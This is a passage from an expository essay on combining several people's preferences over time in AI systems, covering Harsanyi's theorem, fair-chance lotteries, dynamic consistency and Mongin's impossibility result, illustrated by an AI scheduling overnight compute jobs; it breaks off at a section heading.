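# Aggregating stakeholder preferences over time in AI systems: dynamic consistency and impartiality

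## Deciding repeatedly for the same group of people

An AI system that acts for several people needs a rule for combining their interests into one ranking of options. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function, and they developed much of its theory with governments in mind. For a single decision, the rule must specify how much each person counts. Repeated decisions for the same people are harder because a ranking that treats everyone equally now may contradict the plan that treated everyone equally at the start. After a few decisions, some people have done well and others badly, and the system has learned new information.

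Suppose a research group has one machine for overnight computing jobs, and an AI system assigns each night's run to Priya, Marek or Lena. These three are the stakeholders, the people whose interests the system has to take into account. A finished run has a utility of 1 for its owner and a crashed run has a utility of 0, where higher utilities represent outcomes the person prefers.

Everyone, including the system, initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the machine being sound. This is their common prior, the probability they all hold before seeing any evidence. A sound machine finishes 90% of its runs and a faulty one 30%, so tonight's run has a 0.6 probability of finishing. Its expected utility for whoever gets it (each possible utility times its probability, added up) is therefore also 0.6. In the morning, the system uses the result to revise its probabilities, which is called Bayesian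 updating. If the run finished, the probability that the machine is sound rises to 0.75, and the probability that the next run will finish is also 0.75. If it crashed, the probability that the machine is sound falls to 0.125, and the probability that the next run will finish falls to 0.375.

One can draw all this as a decision tree, with a fork wherever the system chooses and another kind of fork wherever chance does. A plan picks one branch at every fork of the system's own. Take two plans for three nights. Both give Priya the first night and Lena the third. Under rotation, Marek gets the second night whatever happens. Under retry, Marek gets it if Priya's run finished, but Priya goes again if it crashed. Multiplying along the branches gives each person's expected utility at the start:

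| Plan | Priya | Marek | Lena | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Retry | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.80 |

### What people ask of the rule

The least controversial demand is the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher, since the opposite ranking would serve nobody. The principle applies to the preferences people hold ex ante, before the uncertainty resolves, so it covers plans and gambles as well as final results. It does not settle the choice between rotation and retry, because Priya does better under one and Marek under the other.

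Anonymity formalizes impartiality. It requires the group's ranking to stay the same when we swap who gets which utility, since nobody should count for less because of who they are.

A rule is dynamically consistent when the option ranked best for a later stage at the time of planning still ranks best once that stage arrives. People cannot rely on a plan that the system will drop. Marek, for example, may spend a day preparing his data because the plan gives him the second night. Hayashi (2015), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, states the condition for two plans that give everyone the same utilities tonight and differ only afterwards. The group ranks the first plan at least as high as the second tonight if and only if, once tonight is over, it ranks the remainder of the first at least as high as the remainder of the second.

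History independence means that the ranking of what can still happen ignores both past outcomes and outcomes that could have occurred but didn't. Nobody can change the past, so it seems that a choice should depend only on what it can still affect. A system that works this way needs no record of who has had what. The condition is also called forward-lookingness and, in work on choice under uncertainty, often consequentialism, though that word means something else in ethics. It applies to the group's ranking of utilities, so a person's own utility can still depend on the past. For example, if Priya needed only one finished run, a second is worth nothing to her, and a history-independent rule can take that into account.

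Dynamic consistency is easy to satisfy on its own, because the system can always rank tomorrow's options as today's ranking ordered them. Hayashi gives the example of someone dividing a cake over many days. Today they want a double portion now and equal portions from tomorrow on, and when tomorrow comes they do want equal portions. These preferences are dynamically consistent but rather absurd, since whatever made today special ought to make tomorrow special when it comes. The interesting results therefore all combine dynamic consistency with another condition that must hold at every stage, and anonymity is an obvious candidate.

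### Two readings of anonymity

Suppose Priya's first run has finished, and the system is choosing between Priya and Marek for the second night. That night's run has a 0.75 chance of finishing, whoever gets it, and so does Lena's on the third night. The expected future utilities for Priya, Marek and Lena, in that order, are (0.75, 0, 0.75) if Priya goes again and (0, 0.75, 0.75) if Marek goes, so the only difference is that Priya's and Marek's values are swapped.

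"Anonymity from here on", which Hayashi calls anonymity at a given history, applies the swap test to what can still happen and ignores what each person has already received or missed. The two options must then tie. Many people will find this odd, because Priya has had a finished run and Marek has had nothing.

Anonymity over whole histories applies the test to complete records. With the first night included, the records are (1.75, 0, 0.75) and (1, 0.75, 0.75), and no swap of names turns one into the other. The rule can therefore favour Marek, as long as it treats (1.75, 0, 0.75) and (0, 1.75, 0.75) as equally good, since they differ only in whether Marek or Priya has the 1.75.

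A complete record also includes missed chances. If Priya's run had crashed, she and Marek would both have nothing, but she would have had a 0.6 chance of a finished run and he would not. Hayashi (2011), an earlier draft with the same title, can account for such chances because it lets the group's ranking after an event depend on the utilities people would have had if the event had not occurred.

The choice between the readings matters once an evaluator cares about equality. Suppose the evaluator dislikes the gap between 0.75 and 0.45 and so strictly prefers rotation to retry at the start. The two plans differ only after a crash, when the choice is between a 0.375 chance for Priya and a 0.375 chance for Marek, with Lena's night unaffected. Under anonymity from here on, the evaluator must now be indifferent between the plans, which violates dynamic consistency. Under anonymity over whole histories,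 the evaluator can still prefer Marek because Priya has had her chance, but this violates history independence.

### Harsanyi's theorem

None of this settles how to trade Priya's interests against Marek's. The economist John Harsanyi (1955) found that the Pareto principle comes close to settling it, provided that the group's preferences and each person's own take the form of expected utility. From these assumptions, none of which mentions adding utilities, he derived a sum of individual utilities. His paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* opens by conceding that the simple sum had not survived criticism, and that Abram Bergson had proposed a function whose form would depend on the evaluator's ethical judgments.

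*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) states the four axioms from which the expected-utility form follows. First, any two prospects are comparable. Second, betterness is transitive. Third, mixing the same chance of another prospect into two prospects does not change which is better. This axiom is called independence, and it later drew objections based on fair chances. Fourth, if one prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and another mixture of them is worse than the second.

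Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem this way. Let every individual satisfy these axioms over lotteries, let the group satisfy them too, and let the Pareto principle connect the two. Then for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

where W is the group's expected utility, Uᵢ is person i's, and b is a constant that affects no comparison. The number aᵢ is person i's welfare weight. A rule of this form is an additive rule.

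A two-person example, adapted from one about fruit by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, illustrates the idea of the proof. In it, the research group has a second machine, so Priya and Marek can each have a full night, half a night or nothing. For both of them, a full night has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0. Priya is indifferent between a certain half night and an 80 per cent chance of a full one, so half a night has utility 0.8 for her. Marek, whose jobs are long, is indifferent when the chance of a full night is 40 per cent, so half a night has utility 0.4 for him. The group has its own scale, from 0 (nothing for either) to 1 (a full night for both). In this example, a full night for Priya alone is at 0.6 on the group's scale, and a full night for Marek alone is at 0.4.

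We can find x, the value to the group of half a night each for Priya and Marek, by comparing two coin flips. In the first, heads gives both of them half a night and tails gives both nothing. In the second, heads gives half a night to Priya alone and tails gives it to Marek alone. Each of them has an even chance of half a night under either flip, so both are indifferent between the flips, and by the Pareto principle the group is too. The first flip is worth half of x to the group. The second is worth half the sum of two values, that of a half night for Priya alone and that of a half night for Marek alone. Since the group is indifferent, x equals that sum.

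Priya regards half a night as equal to an 80 per cent chance of a full one, and Marek gets nothing in either case, so the group must be indifferent too. The value of half a night for Priya alone is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. By the same reasoning, the value for Marek alone is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding the two gives x = 0.64, which is Priya's utility times 0.6 plus Marek's times 0.4. The same steps with full nights give 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, as they should.

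The main ethical question is how to compare the two coin flips. Priya and Marek always end up equally well off in the first flip and never do in the second. Someone who minds unequal results might prefer the first, even though each person's prospects are the same in both. The ex ante Pareto principle rules out that preference.

Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a short general proof for finitely many outcomes. Each utility function is treated as a vector with one entry per outcome. If the group's vector were not a linear combination of the individuals' vectors and a constant vector, it would have a nonzero component w at right angles to all of them. Starting from a lottery in which every outcome is equally likely, a small shift of the probabilities in the direction of w keeps their sum at one and leaves each individual's expected utility unchanged. But it changes the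 group's expected utility in proportion to the squared length of w. Every individual would then be indifferent between the two lotteries while the group was not, which contradicts the Pareto principle, so w must be zero.

This argument uses only the indifference half of the principle, and that half allows weights of any sign. Hänni points out that a group that maximised the negative of the sum of everyone's utilities would satisfy it. Positive weights also require the strict half, under which the group ranks one option above another if at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off.

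The theorem concerns a single choice among lotteries, but it extends easily to the three nights because a plan is a lottery over complete records. If Marek has a weight of 2 and the others have 1, rotation scores 2.40 at the start and retry scores 2.25. After a crash, Marek's turn scores 0.75 and Priya's 0.375, again in Marek's favour. The gap of 0.15 at the start is the gap of 0.375 after a crash multiplied by the 0.4 probability of a crash, so the two gaps always have the same sign. What people have already received adds the same amount to both options' scores, so it doesn't affect the comparison. An additive rule with constant weights and a common prior therefore has dynamic consistency and history independence, and if the weights are equal it also passes both readings of anonymity. But with equal weights, rotation and retry both score 1.80, so the rule doesn't capture the difference that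 the equality-minded evaluator cared about.

### What the theorem leaves open

Priya's weight of 0.6 and Marek's weight of 0.4 were stipulated. Any other pair of positive numbers adding up to 1, including 0.99 and 0.01, would also have satisfied the theorem. So Harsanyi's assumptions lead to a weighted sum but don't determine whether the weights are fair.

One also can't tell from the weights whether the group's ranking is impartial, because the axioms determine a person's utility function only up to its zero point and unit. If one measures Priya's utility on a scale where a full night is 0.6, and Marek's on a scale where it is 0.4, both weights become 1 and the group's ranking doesn't change. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this freedom to write the result as a plain sum. Harsanyi later did much the same, but Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies the step. They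 think Harsanyi was closer to the truth in 1955, when he allowed each evaluator to have their own weighting.

Equal weights are meaningful only with two assumptions from outside the theorem. The first is a common scale, on which a unit of utility counts the same for Priya as for Marek (work from 2019 onward examines how to choose it). The second is anonymity. On the common scale, the additive rule values an outcome that gives Priya one unit and Marek none at Priya's weight, and the reverse outcome at Marek's. Anonymity requires the two outcomes to tie, so the weights must be equal.

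Harsanyi's other argument, from 1953, does give everyone equal weight. An observer judges social arrangements without knowing which member of the group they will be, and assumes an equal chance of being each one, with that person's preferences. If the observer maximises expected utility, they rank arrangements by the average of everyone's utilities. The weights are equal because of the assumption that ignorance should be represented by equal chances, which John Rawls rejected. Mongin and Pivato note that the argument also leaves the problem of scale unsolved, because one can rewrite the average with any positive weights by changing each person's unit of utility to match.

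A person's utilities may not measure how much good each outcome does them. Suppose somebody prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500. On their utility scale, the step from $500 to $1,000 is then larger than the step from nothing to $500. Amartya Sen argued from 1969 on that the axioms don't justify concluding that the second $500 would do them more good than the first, because the comparison only restates their attitude to risk. Similarly, Priya's 0.8 for half a night on the machine might reflect how useful half a night is to her or how much she dislikes gambling, and a system that infers utilities from choices among gambles cannot distinguish these explanations.

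Mongin and Pivato think the critics sometimes claim too much. The axioms do not imply that these utilities measure welfare, but they do not rule it out, and several sets of additional axioms would give the utilities that meaning. This position seems logically right, though anyone who wants to call the weighted sum impartial still has to justify doing so.

The assumption that people agree on probabilities has caused more problems. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, observe that Harsanyi's framework assumes known, objective probabilities for every risk, and that it is unclear whether any exist for a pandemic, or a financial crisis in 2060. Priya, Marek and Lena all started with a probability of one half. If their probabilities had differed, the theorem as stated would not cover them, and results from 1979 onward show that it fails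 when people disagree about the facts.

### Early use in the debate on AI

Writers on AI have discussed the theorem in relation to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns designers that an AI may make a choice that is worse for everyone unless it maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities. By this argument, adding a separate term for equality creates that risk.

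In one commenter's example, Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. Both prefer the cure for breast cancer. Suppose the AI counts Alice double on breast cancer, which mostly affects women, and Bob double on prostate cancer. The totals are then 180 for breast cancer and 210 for prostate cancer, so the AI picks the cure that both of them wanted less. Each adjustment sounds reasonable by itself, but the AI goes wrong because the weights change with the option being evaluated.

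The post's author was confident that anyone who disliked the conclusion had "better learn to like it", but commenters questioned the premises. One pointed out that the argument assumes a fixed group of people with fixed preferences. The author agreed and added the assumption to the post, defending it on the grounds that an AI whose values followed a changing population would be dynamically inconsistent. The author thought the theorem would still apply to a changing population, but that people (and perhaps the AI) would then have an incentive to create, destroy or modify other people to change the sum. Hänni lists an AI agent acting for a group of humans among the theorem's possible applications, but cautions that for many items on that list it is far from trivial how the theorem applies, or whether it does.

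Another commenter raised a fairness problem that arises even with a fixed population. One agent gets utility 1 if most of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and a second agent feels the same about staples. Without the AI they would fight, and each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning. If the AI picks either paperclips or staples outright, the agent who wanted the other is worse off than if they had fought. A coin flip gives each a 50 per cent chance, which both prefer to the fight. So an AI that must leave neither agent worse off has to strictly prefer the coin flip to either of its results, which no expected utility maximiser can do.

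## 1967 to 1996: fair chances and forward-looking choice

Economists had been arguing about coin flips of this kind for decades before the exchange on LessWrong. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's paper of almost the same name, Diamond (1967) used one to object to the weighted sum. Epstein and Segal (1992) retell his example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one indivisible good and can either give it to A or toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, who are identical. The expected utilities are (1, 0) if A gets the good outright and (0.5, 0.5) if the coin decides. Both pairs add up to 1, so a sum with equal weights ranks the two policies as equally good. That ranking is defensible, since exactly one person ends up with the good either way, but many people think the toss is better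 because it gives both of them a chance.

The group's indifference between giving A the good outright and tossing a coin for it comes from applying the independence axiom to the group's ranking. The Pareto principle doesn't require it, because A prefers getting the good outright and B prefers the toss. The group is indifferent between A getting the good and B getting it. Mixing a half chance of "A gets it" into each option gives A the good for certain in the first case and the coin toss in the second, and by independence the group must still be indifferent. Someone who thinks the group should prefer the toss therefore has to give up independence for the group, though each person's own preferences can still satisfy it.

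Epstein and Segal cite a court case in support of Diamond's intuition. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. At his trial, Judge Baldwin said that the crew should have drawn lots, as the fairest way to choose among people with equal rights. He added that only some such method guards against partiality and oppression. This second point is a separate argument for lotteries, that they stop a crew from picking the people it likes least. Even someone who sees nothing fair in a lottery can accept that argument.

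### The mother's treat

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina told a story, which Hayashi quotes, about what happens after the coin has landed. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she strictly prefers a fair toss to any other pair of chances, including giving it to either child outright. Before the toss, Benjamin gets her to confirm in writing that she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to Abigail. He loses, and as his mother is about to hand Abigail the treat, he produces the signed statement and demands another toss.

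If the mother agrees to a second toss, Abigail gets the treat only by winning twice, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Benjamin gets it if he wins either toss, so his chance is 3/4. The mother likes that less than the even chances she wanted at the start. If Benjamin can demand three extra tosses, Abigail's chance falls to 1/16. If both children can demand another toss whenever they lose, nobody ever gets the treat.

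Machina's mother says "You had your chance!" and refuses to toss the coin again, and he thinks she is right. Suppose a second mother with the same preferences has just found a treat and hasn't tossed a coin yet. Both mothers can now give the treat to Abigail, give it to Benjamin or toss a coin. The second mother tosses, while Machina's mother gives it to Abigail. Their situations differ only in that Machina's Benjamin has already had a half chance and lost, and history independence forbids his mother to take that into account. In Machina's terms, the branch of the decision tree on which Benjamin won still matters to her after it has been snipped off.

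Hayashi isn't satisfied with the mother's answer as it stands. If she refuses only because she is following the judgment she made before the toss, she may have no good ethical reason for refusing now.

### A rule that ranks the toss first

Epstein and Segal looked for a formal rule that the mother could be using. They kept the Pareto principle and expected utility for each individual, but replaced independence for the group with two other conditions. The first, mixture symmetry, is weaker than independence. If the group is indifferent between two options, it must also be indifferent between a lottery that gives the first option a 1/3 chance and the second a 2/3 chance, and the same lottery with the chances swapped. The same applies to any other pair of chances. The second condition, randomization preference, contradicts independence. If the group is indifferent between two options but some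 people prefer one and some the other, the group must strictly prefer a fair toss between them to either option.

Together with a technical continuity condition, these conditions hold exactly when a quadratic function of people's expected utilities represents the group's ranking. The function must increase with each person's expected utility and be strictly quasi-concave, meaning that the midpoint between two different but equally good distributions of expected utility is better than either.

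For two people, the simplest example is the product of their expected utilities. Say that a child has utility 2 with the treat and 1 without it:

| Procedure | Abigail | Benjamin | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abigail | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Toss once | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Toss once, and again if Benjamin loses | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3 | 2.1875 |

The sum is 3 in every row, so an additive rule ranks the procedures equally. The product is highest for the single toss, lower for the double toss and lowest for the outright gift, which matches the mother's ranking. This ranking depends on her multiplying expected utilities. Once the treat has gone to someone, the product of the actual utilities is 2 × 1 = 2 whoever has it, so if she calculated the product for each outcome and then averaged, she would get 2 with or without a toss and see no advantage in tossing.

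The product belongs to a family of rules that Epstein and Segal describe for positive utilities. For two people, it is

W = A(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂

where A is at least 0 and less than 1. With A = 0 this is twice the product. As A approaches 1, W approaches (u₁ + u₂)², which ranks options exactly as the sum does. One can rewrite any rule in the family as the square of average utility minus a penalty for the variance between people, so A sets how much the group minds inequality in expected utility.

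These rules require more information about utility than the sum does. Suppose we add 10 to Abigail's utility in every outcome. This changes neither her preferences nor any comparison of sums. But the product is now 12 × 1 = 12 if she gets the treat and 11 × 2 = 22 if Benjamin does, so the mother is no longer indifferent between the two outcomes. To use such a rule, we have to know where each person's zero point lies, and Epstein and Segal assume a scale on which it makes sense to call one person twice as well off as another.

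Many functions would rank the toss first, and mixture symmetry narrows them to quadratic ones. Epstein and Segal find the condition compelling, but they reject a version of it for three options. In that version, if the group is indifferent between p, q and r, swapping the probabilities of p and q in a lottery over all three makes it neither better nor worse. If r is the same option as q, one can turn any lottery over p and q into any other by changing how q's total probability is split between q and r and then swapping, so a toss would be no better than choosing p or q outright. They argue that the third option destroys the symmetry between p and q. That is true when r equals q, but I expect some readers who accept the condition for two options to find the version for three almost as natural.

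Even with a quadratic rule, the group can't simply apply the same formula again after the coin toss. In Epstein and Segal's example, two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. If the group tosses a coin for the health and gives each person one unit of money, each has an expected utility of 5 + 2 = 7, and the product of their expected utilities is 49. If the loser of the toss gets all the money instead, each expects 6.5 and the product is 42.25. So the group plans to divide the money equally. But once someone has won the health, equal division gives a product of 12 × 2 = 24, while giving all the money to the loser gives 10 × 3 = 30. A group that maximizes the product again at this point will drop its plan, although nothing unexpected has happened. Epstein and Segal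 avoid this by letting the ranking after the toss depend on the chances people had before it, which also justifies the mother's refusal.

Harsanyi objected in 1975 that nature already runs a lottery when it distributes genes and luck, and asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer. Epstein and Segal reply that once nature has held a lottery, a second one is no improvement. They imagine a world where organ transplants are free and riskless. When someone's organ fails, society could do nothing, or it could pick a person at random and force them to swap organs. An additive rule ranks these policies equally, which seems wrong. Under Epstein and Segal's rule, a group that counts nature's lottery strictly prefers to leave the organs alone.

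The reply depends on when the record starts. Suppose two people differ only in eye colour and one must go to war. If a rule for drafting the green-eyed person was in place before they were born, both had an equal chance of avoiding the draft, and one may think they need no further lottery. If we start counting today, they have equal claims and should draw lots. Epstein and Segal say that their model leaves the starting date and the initial welfare weights unspecified. I think this is a gap for anyone who wants to use the rule. Benjamin could argue that Abigail also won last week's toss, and the axioms don't determine whether that toss counts.

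### Deciding before or after the uncertainty resolves

The health-and-money example depends on whether the group chooses before or after the toss. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) studied this question for rules that pick one distribution of utilities from each set of feasible distributions. His linearity condition requires people's expected utilities to be the same whether the group chooses before or after the uncertainty resolves. Together with Pareto optimality, it implies that the rule is utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities.

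To see how an egalitarian rule violates linearity, suppose a coin toss determines how much Priya and Marek benefit from a night on their machine. After heads, the whole night is worth 6 to Priya or 3 to Marek. After tails, it is worth 3 to Priya or 6 to Marek. They can share the night in any proportion. If the group waits for the toss and then equalises their utilities, it gives a third of the night to the person who benefits more, and each of them gets 2. If it equalises their expected utilities before the toss, it can promise the whole night to whoever benefits more, and each of them expects 3. Maximising the sum with equal weights gives the whole night to whoever benefits more, whether the group chooses before or after the toss.

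Myerson's other theorem uses a weaker condition called concavity, under which nobody can expect to gain if the group waits to choose. Concavity, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives (removing options the group wouldn't have chosen doesn't change its choice) together allow both utilitarian and egalitarian rules. So an egalitarian can say that everyone should want the group to plan ahead, but still has to explain why the group should stick to the plan. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) showed that the two-person rules satisfying linearity and a weak Pareto condition are exactly the utilitarian rules that break ties in an egalitarian way, so equality matters only when the weighted sums are equal.

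Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, a paper published in a 1996 collection, reached the weighted sum from decision trees. He does not assume that the group has a ranking at all. He starts from a norm that specifies which choices are acceptable at each fork of a tree, and he imposes three axioms on it:

- The norm covers every logically possible finite tree.
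- What it prescribes at a fork is the same whether one regards the fork as part of a larger tree or as part of the smaller tree that remains once earlier branches are gone. Hammond calls this consistency.
- If two trees make the same lotteries over consequences available, the norm leads to the same lotteries in both. Hammond calls this consequentialism.

From these he derives a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. A continuity axiom then gives expected utility for the group.

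Machina's mother shows why the axioms exclude a preference for tossing a coin. Offered a choice between giving Abigail the treat and tossing a coin, she tosses. Offered a choice between a lottery with even chances and one that gives Abigail a 1/4 chance and Benjamin 3/4, she takes the even chances. Now consider a decision tree that begins with a toss. If Benjamin wins, he gets the treat. If Abigail wins, the mother can give her the treat or toss again. At the start, this tree offers the same two lotteries, so consequentialism requires the mother to choose even chances, which means giving Abigail the treat if she wins. But once Abigail has won, the remaining tree is identical to the simple choice between giving her the treat and tossing, so consistency requires the mother to toss again. She can't do both, so no norm that satisfies the axioms can include her preferences.

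Hammond's consistency axiom already contains history independence, because the remaining tree has no trace of the branch that chance removed. He considers the axiom almost a tautology, since the remaining tree is all that the decision maker faces. In a passage quoted in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), Machina objects that arguments of this type tacitly assume consequentialism, a dynamic version of the separability that critics of expected utility reject. I think he is right that the argument shouldn't persuade the mother, because she already believes that Benjamin's lost chance matters and the axioms assume that it doesn't. She can still learn from Hammond that she must keep track of lost chances if she wants to be consistent.

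To get from expected utility to a sum, Hammond adds two conditions about individuals. The first is that only each person's own probabilities matter, not how people's outcomes are correlated, so the two coin flips over half nights for Priya and Marek are again equally good. The second is that when a decision affects only one person, the group should choose what is right for that person. The conditions of Harsanyi's theorem then hold, and the sum follows. Hayashi summarises Hammond's work as showing that a rule that respects the Pareto principle can be both dynamically consistent and forward-looking only if it maximises a weighted sum of individual expected utilities. Harsanyi had assumed that the group maximises expected utility, whereas Hammond derives this from how the group behaves over time.

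### Counting the fair chance as part of the outcome

A reply associated with the philosopher John Broome keeps expected utility but changes how outcomes are described. "Abigail has the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail has the treat because her mother picked her" become different outcomes, and the first can be better. Bradley and Stefánsson examine this approach in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* and suggest that a chance of a good can be valuable in itself, and that a 50% chance of a good can have more than half the good's value. They leave open whether to include the chances in the outcomes or give up the axiom that rules out a preference for the toss.

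Suppose the treat is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and having had a fair chance is worth 0.1 to each child. Giving the treat to Abigail outright yields a total of 1. Tossing a coin and honouring the result yields 1.2, whoever wins. If the mother tosses again after Benjamin loses, Abigail's overall chance becomes 1/4 and Benjamin's 3/4, so the total falls back to 1 because their chances were not equal. A mother who adds up utilities will therefore toss once and give the treat to the winner. Hammond's argument no longer excludes her, because tossing again after Abigail has won destroys a fair chance, while tossing a coin for a newly found treat creates one. Since the two choices now have different consequences, she can treat them differently without being inconsistent.

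Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a case in which fairness is less efficient. A decision maker can give a good to R, or toss a coin to decide whether B or G gets it. The good is worth 1 to R, but only 0.9 to the winner of the toss because tossing leaves the winner slightly worse off. If B wins, it would be more efficient to give the good to R instead. A decision maker who expects to do that has no reason to toss, and will give the good to R from the start. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that a decision maker who cares about equal chances will toss the coin and give the good to the winner, because giving it to R afterwards would take away the fair chance that B and G had received. They also mention a compatible explanation, that B owns the good after winning the toss.

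They accept that describing outcomes this broadly satisfies consequentialism "at least formally" but may violate the idea behind it. Hammond welcomes broad descriptions. He concedes that consequentialism becomes a tautology if one can always add to the list of consequences, but he would rather people argued about what belongs on the list.

But the requirement then excludes very little. A mother might give Abigail a second toss whenever she loses the first, but never give Benjamin one. Abigail's chance of winning is then 3/4. If the mother counts "Abigail loses after a single toss" as an especially bad outcome, she is consistent and maximises expected utility. Nearly any pattern of favouritism can be made consistent in this way. To object to the mother's favouritism, we need anonymity or an argument about what the children are entitled to, and we would need the same argument without any theorem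 about decision trees.

It also matters whether the fair chance benefits the children themselves. In the calculation above, having had one made each child 0.1 better off, so the weighted sum of their utilities could include the benefit. If the children instead cared only about the treat and its probability, they would be indifferent between a fair toss and an unfair procedure that happened to give each of them the same chance. The Pareto principle, which Harsanyi assumes, would then require the group to be indifferent too, and a mother who still preferred the toss for its fairness would violate it. In either case, someone who applies the rule after the toss needs to know that it took place, so the description of the outcomes must now include the record that a history-independent rule seemed to make unnecessary.

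## 1979 to 2004: people who disagree about the facts

Abigail and Benjamin both knew that the coin was fair, and Harsanyi's theorem requires this kind of agreement. Suppose instead that a technician has repaired the research group's machine, and nobody will know until Monday whether the repair worked. Priya thinks the probability that it worked is 0.8, and Marek thinks it is 0.2. They have the same evidence but started with different priors.

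Economists usually model such people with the theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954. In it, a person ranks prospects, each of which specifies an outcome for every state of the world (here, "the repair worked" and "the repair failed") but no probabilities. Savage proved that anyone whose ranking satisfies his seven axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with a unique set of probabilities, which an observer can work out from the ranking. Two people can satisfy the axioms and still have different probabilities.

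Howard Raiffa noticed in 1968 that averaging experts' probabilities and utilities, which seems a natural way to give the group its own, can reverse a preference they all share. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) recount this in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Every expert on a panel may prefer option a to option b, while b comes out ahead on the averages. Raiffa thought b was the right choice in such cases, despite the experts' unanimity.

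Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, asked whether a better procedure could avoid the conflict. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. This is sensible because a group shouldn't think a repair is more likely to have worked just because its members want it to have worked. They also required the procedure for beliefs to respect unanimity, and the group's choices to be Pareto optimal. The only procedures for beliefs that meet these requirements are dictatorial, meaning that the group has to adopt one member's probabilities whatever the others think.

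### Mongin's theorem

One might suspect that keeping beliefs and values apart caused the trouble. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, did without that requirement. He took one fixed set of individual rankings and asked whether any suitable group ranking exists. For two people, Mongin and Pivato give the conditions as follows:

- Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies Savage's axioms.
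- The group's ranking satisfies them too.
- The group respects the ex ante Pareto principle, both for unanimous indifference and for cases where somebody gains and nobody loses.
- There is at least one pair of prospects that both people rank the same way.

If the two people's utility functions differ in more than zero point and unit, all four conditions can hold only if the two people assign the same probabilities.

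Weaker versions of the Pareto principle allow some group rankings, but not attractive ones. Mongin shows that if the group has to respect only unanimous indifference, or only unanimous strict preference, some form of dictatorship follows, in which the group takes either its probabilities or its utility function from one member. For larger groups, this result requires that no member's probabilities or utilities are a combination of other members'. If some member's are, compromises can exist.

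A choice between two plans shows where the clash comes from. The research group has one night to give away on a second, reliable machine, and the night is worth 1 to whoever gets it. The group can make the recipient depend on whether the repair to the old machine worked:

| Plan | If the repair worked | If the repair failed | Priya expects | Marek expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Priya gets the night | Marek gets the night | 0.8 | 0.8 |
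| Crossed | Marek gets the night | Priya gets the night | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Priya and Marek both prefer the matched plan, so by the Pareto principle the group must prefer it too. But a group that treats them equally is indifferent to which of them gets the night. One of them gets it under either plan, so the two plans have the same expected utility for the group, whatever probability it gives to the repair. A group that maximises expected utility therefore can't satisfy both anonymity and the Pareto principle here.

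Unequal weights don't remove the problem. Harsanyi's reasoning still applies to the group's ranking of prospects, so the group must value each prospect by a weighted sum of expected utilities, with each person's expectation calculated from that person's own probabilities. If both weights are 1, the value is

W = 0.8 × Priya's utility if the repair worked + 0.2 × Marek's utility if the repair worked + 0.2 × Priya's utility if the repair failed + 0.8 × Marek's utility if the repair failed

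A unit of utility for Priya therefore counts four times as much as a unit for Marek if the repair worked, and a quarter as much if it failed. An expected utility maximiser has one utility function for all states, so it must trade Priya's utility against Marek's at the same rate in both. Doubling Priya's weight changes the rates to 8 and 1/2, and no positive weight makes them equal. The rates are equal only if both people have the same probabilities, and the difference between the rates stops mattering only if one person has a weight of zero or both have the same utilities. An evaluator who keeps the full Pareto principle must accept rates that depend on the state. Later work on machines with several owners turned these rates into welfare weights that change with the evidence.

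The disagreement doesn't have to be as large as Priya and Marek's. Suppose she puts the probability that the repair worked at 0.6 and he puts it at 0.55, so both think it probably worked. They also agree that an unrelated roulette-style wheel has a 0.87 probability of stopping on red. The probability that the repair worked and the wheel stops on red is then about 0.52 for Priya and 0.48 for Marek. If Priya gets the night if both things happen and Marek gets it otherwise, both again prefer this plan to its reverse. Under Savage's axioms, events like this exist whenever two people's probabilities differ at all.

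The group can't avoid the impossibility just by giving up expected utility, as Epstein and Segal did for the sake of fair chances. According to Mongin and Pivato, the impossibility still holds if the group satisfies only statewise dominance, a much weaker condition under which a prospect is better if its outcome is better in every state. The matched and crossed plans illustrate this, because their outcomes are equally good in every state for a group that treats Priya and Marek equally.

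### The bridge and the duel

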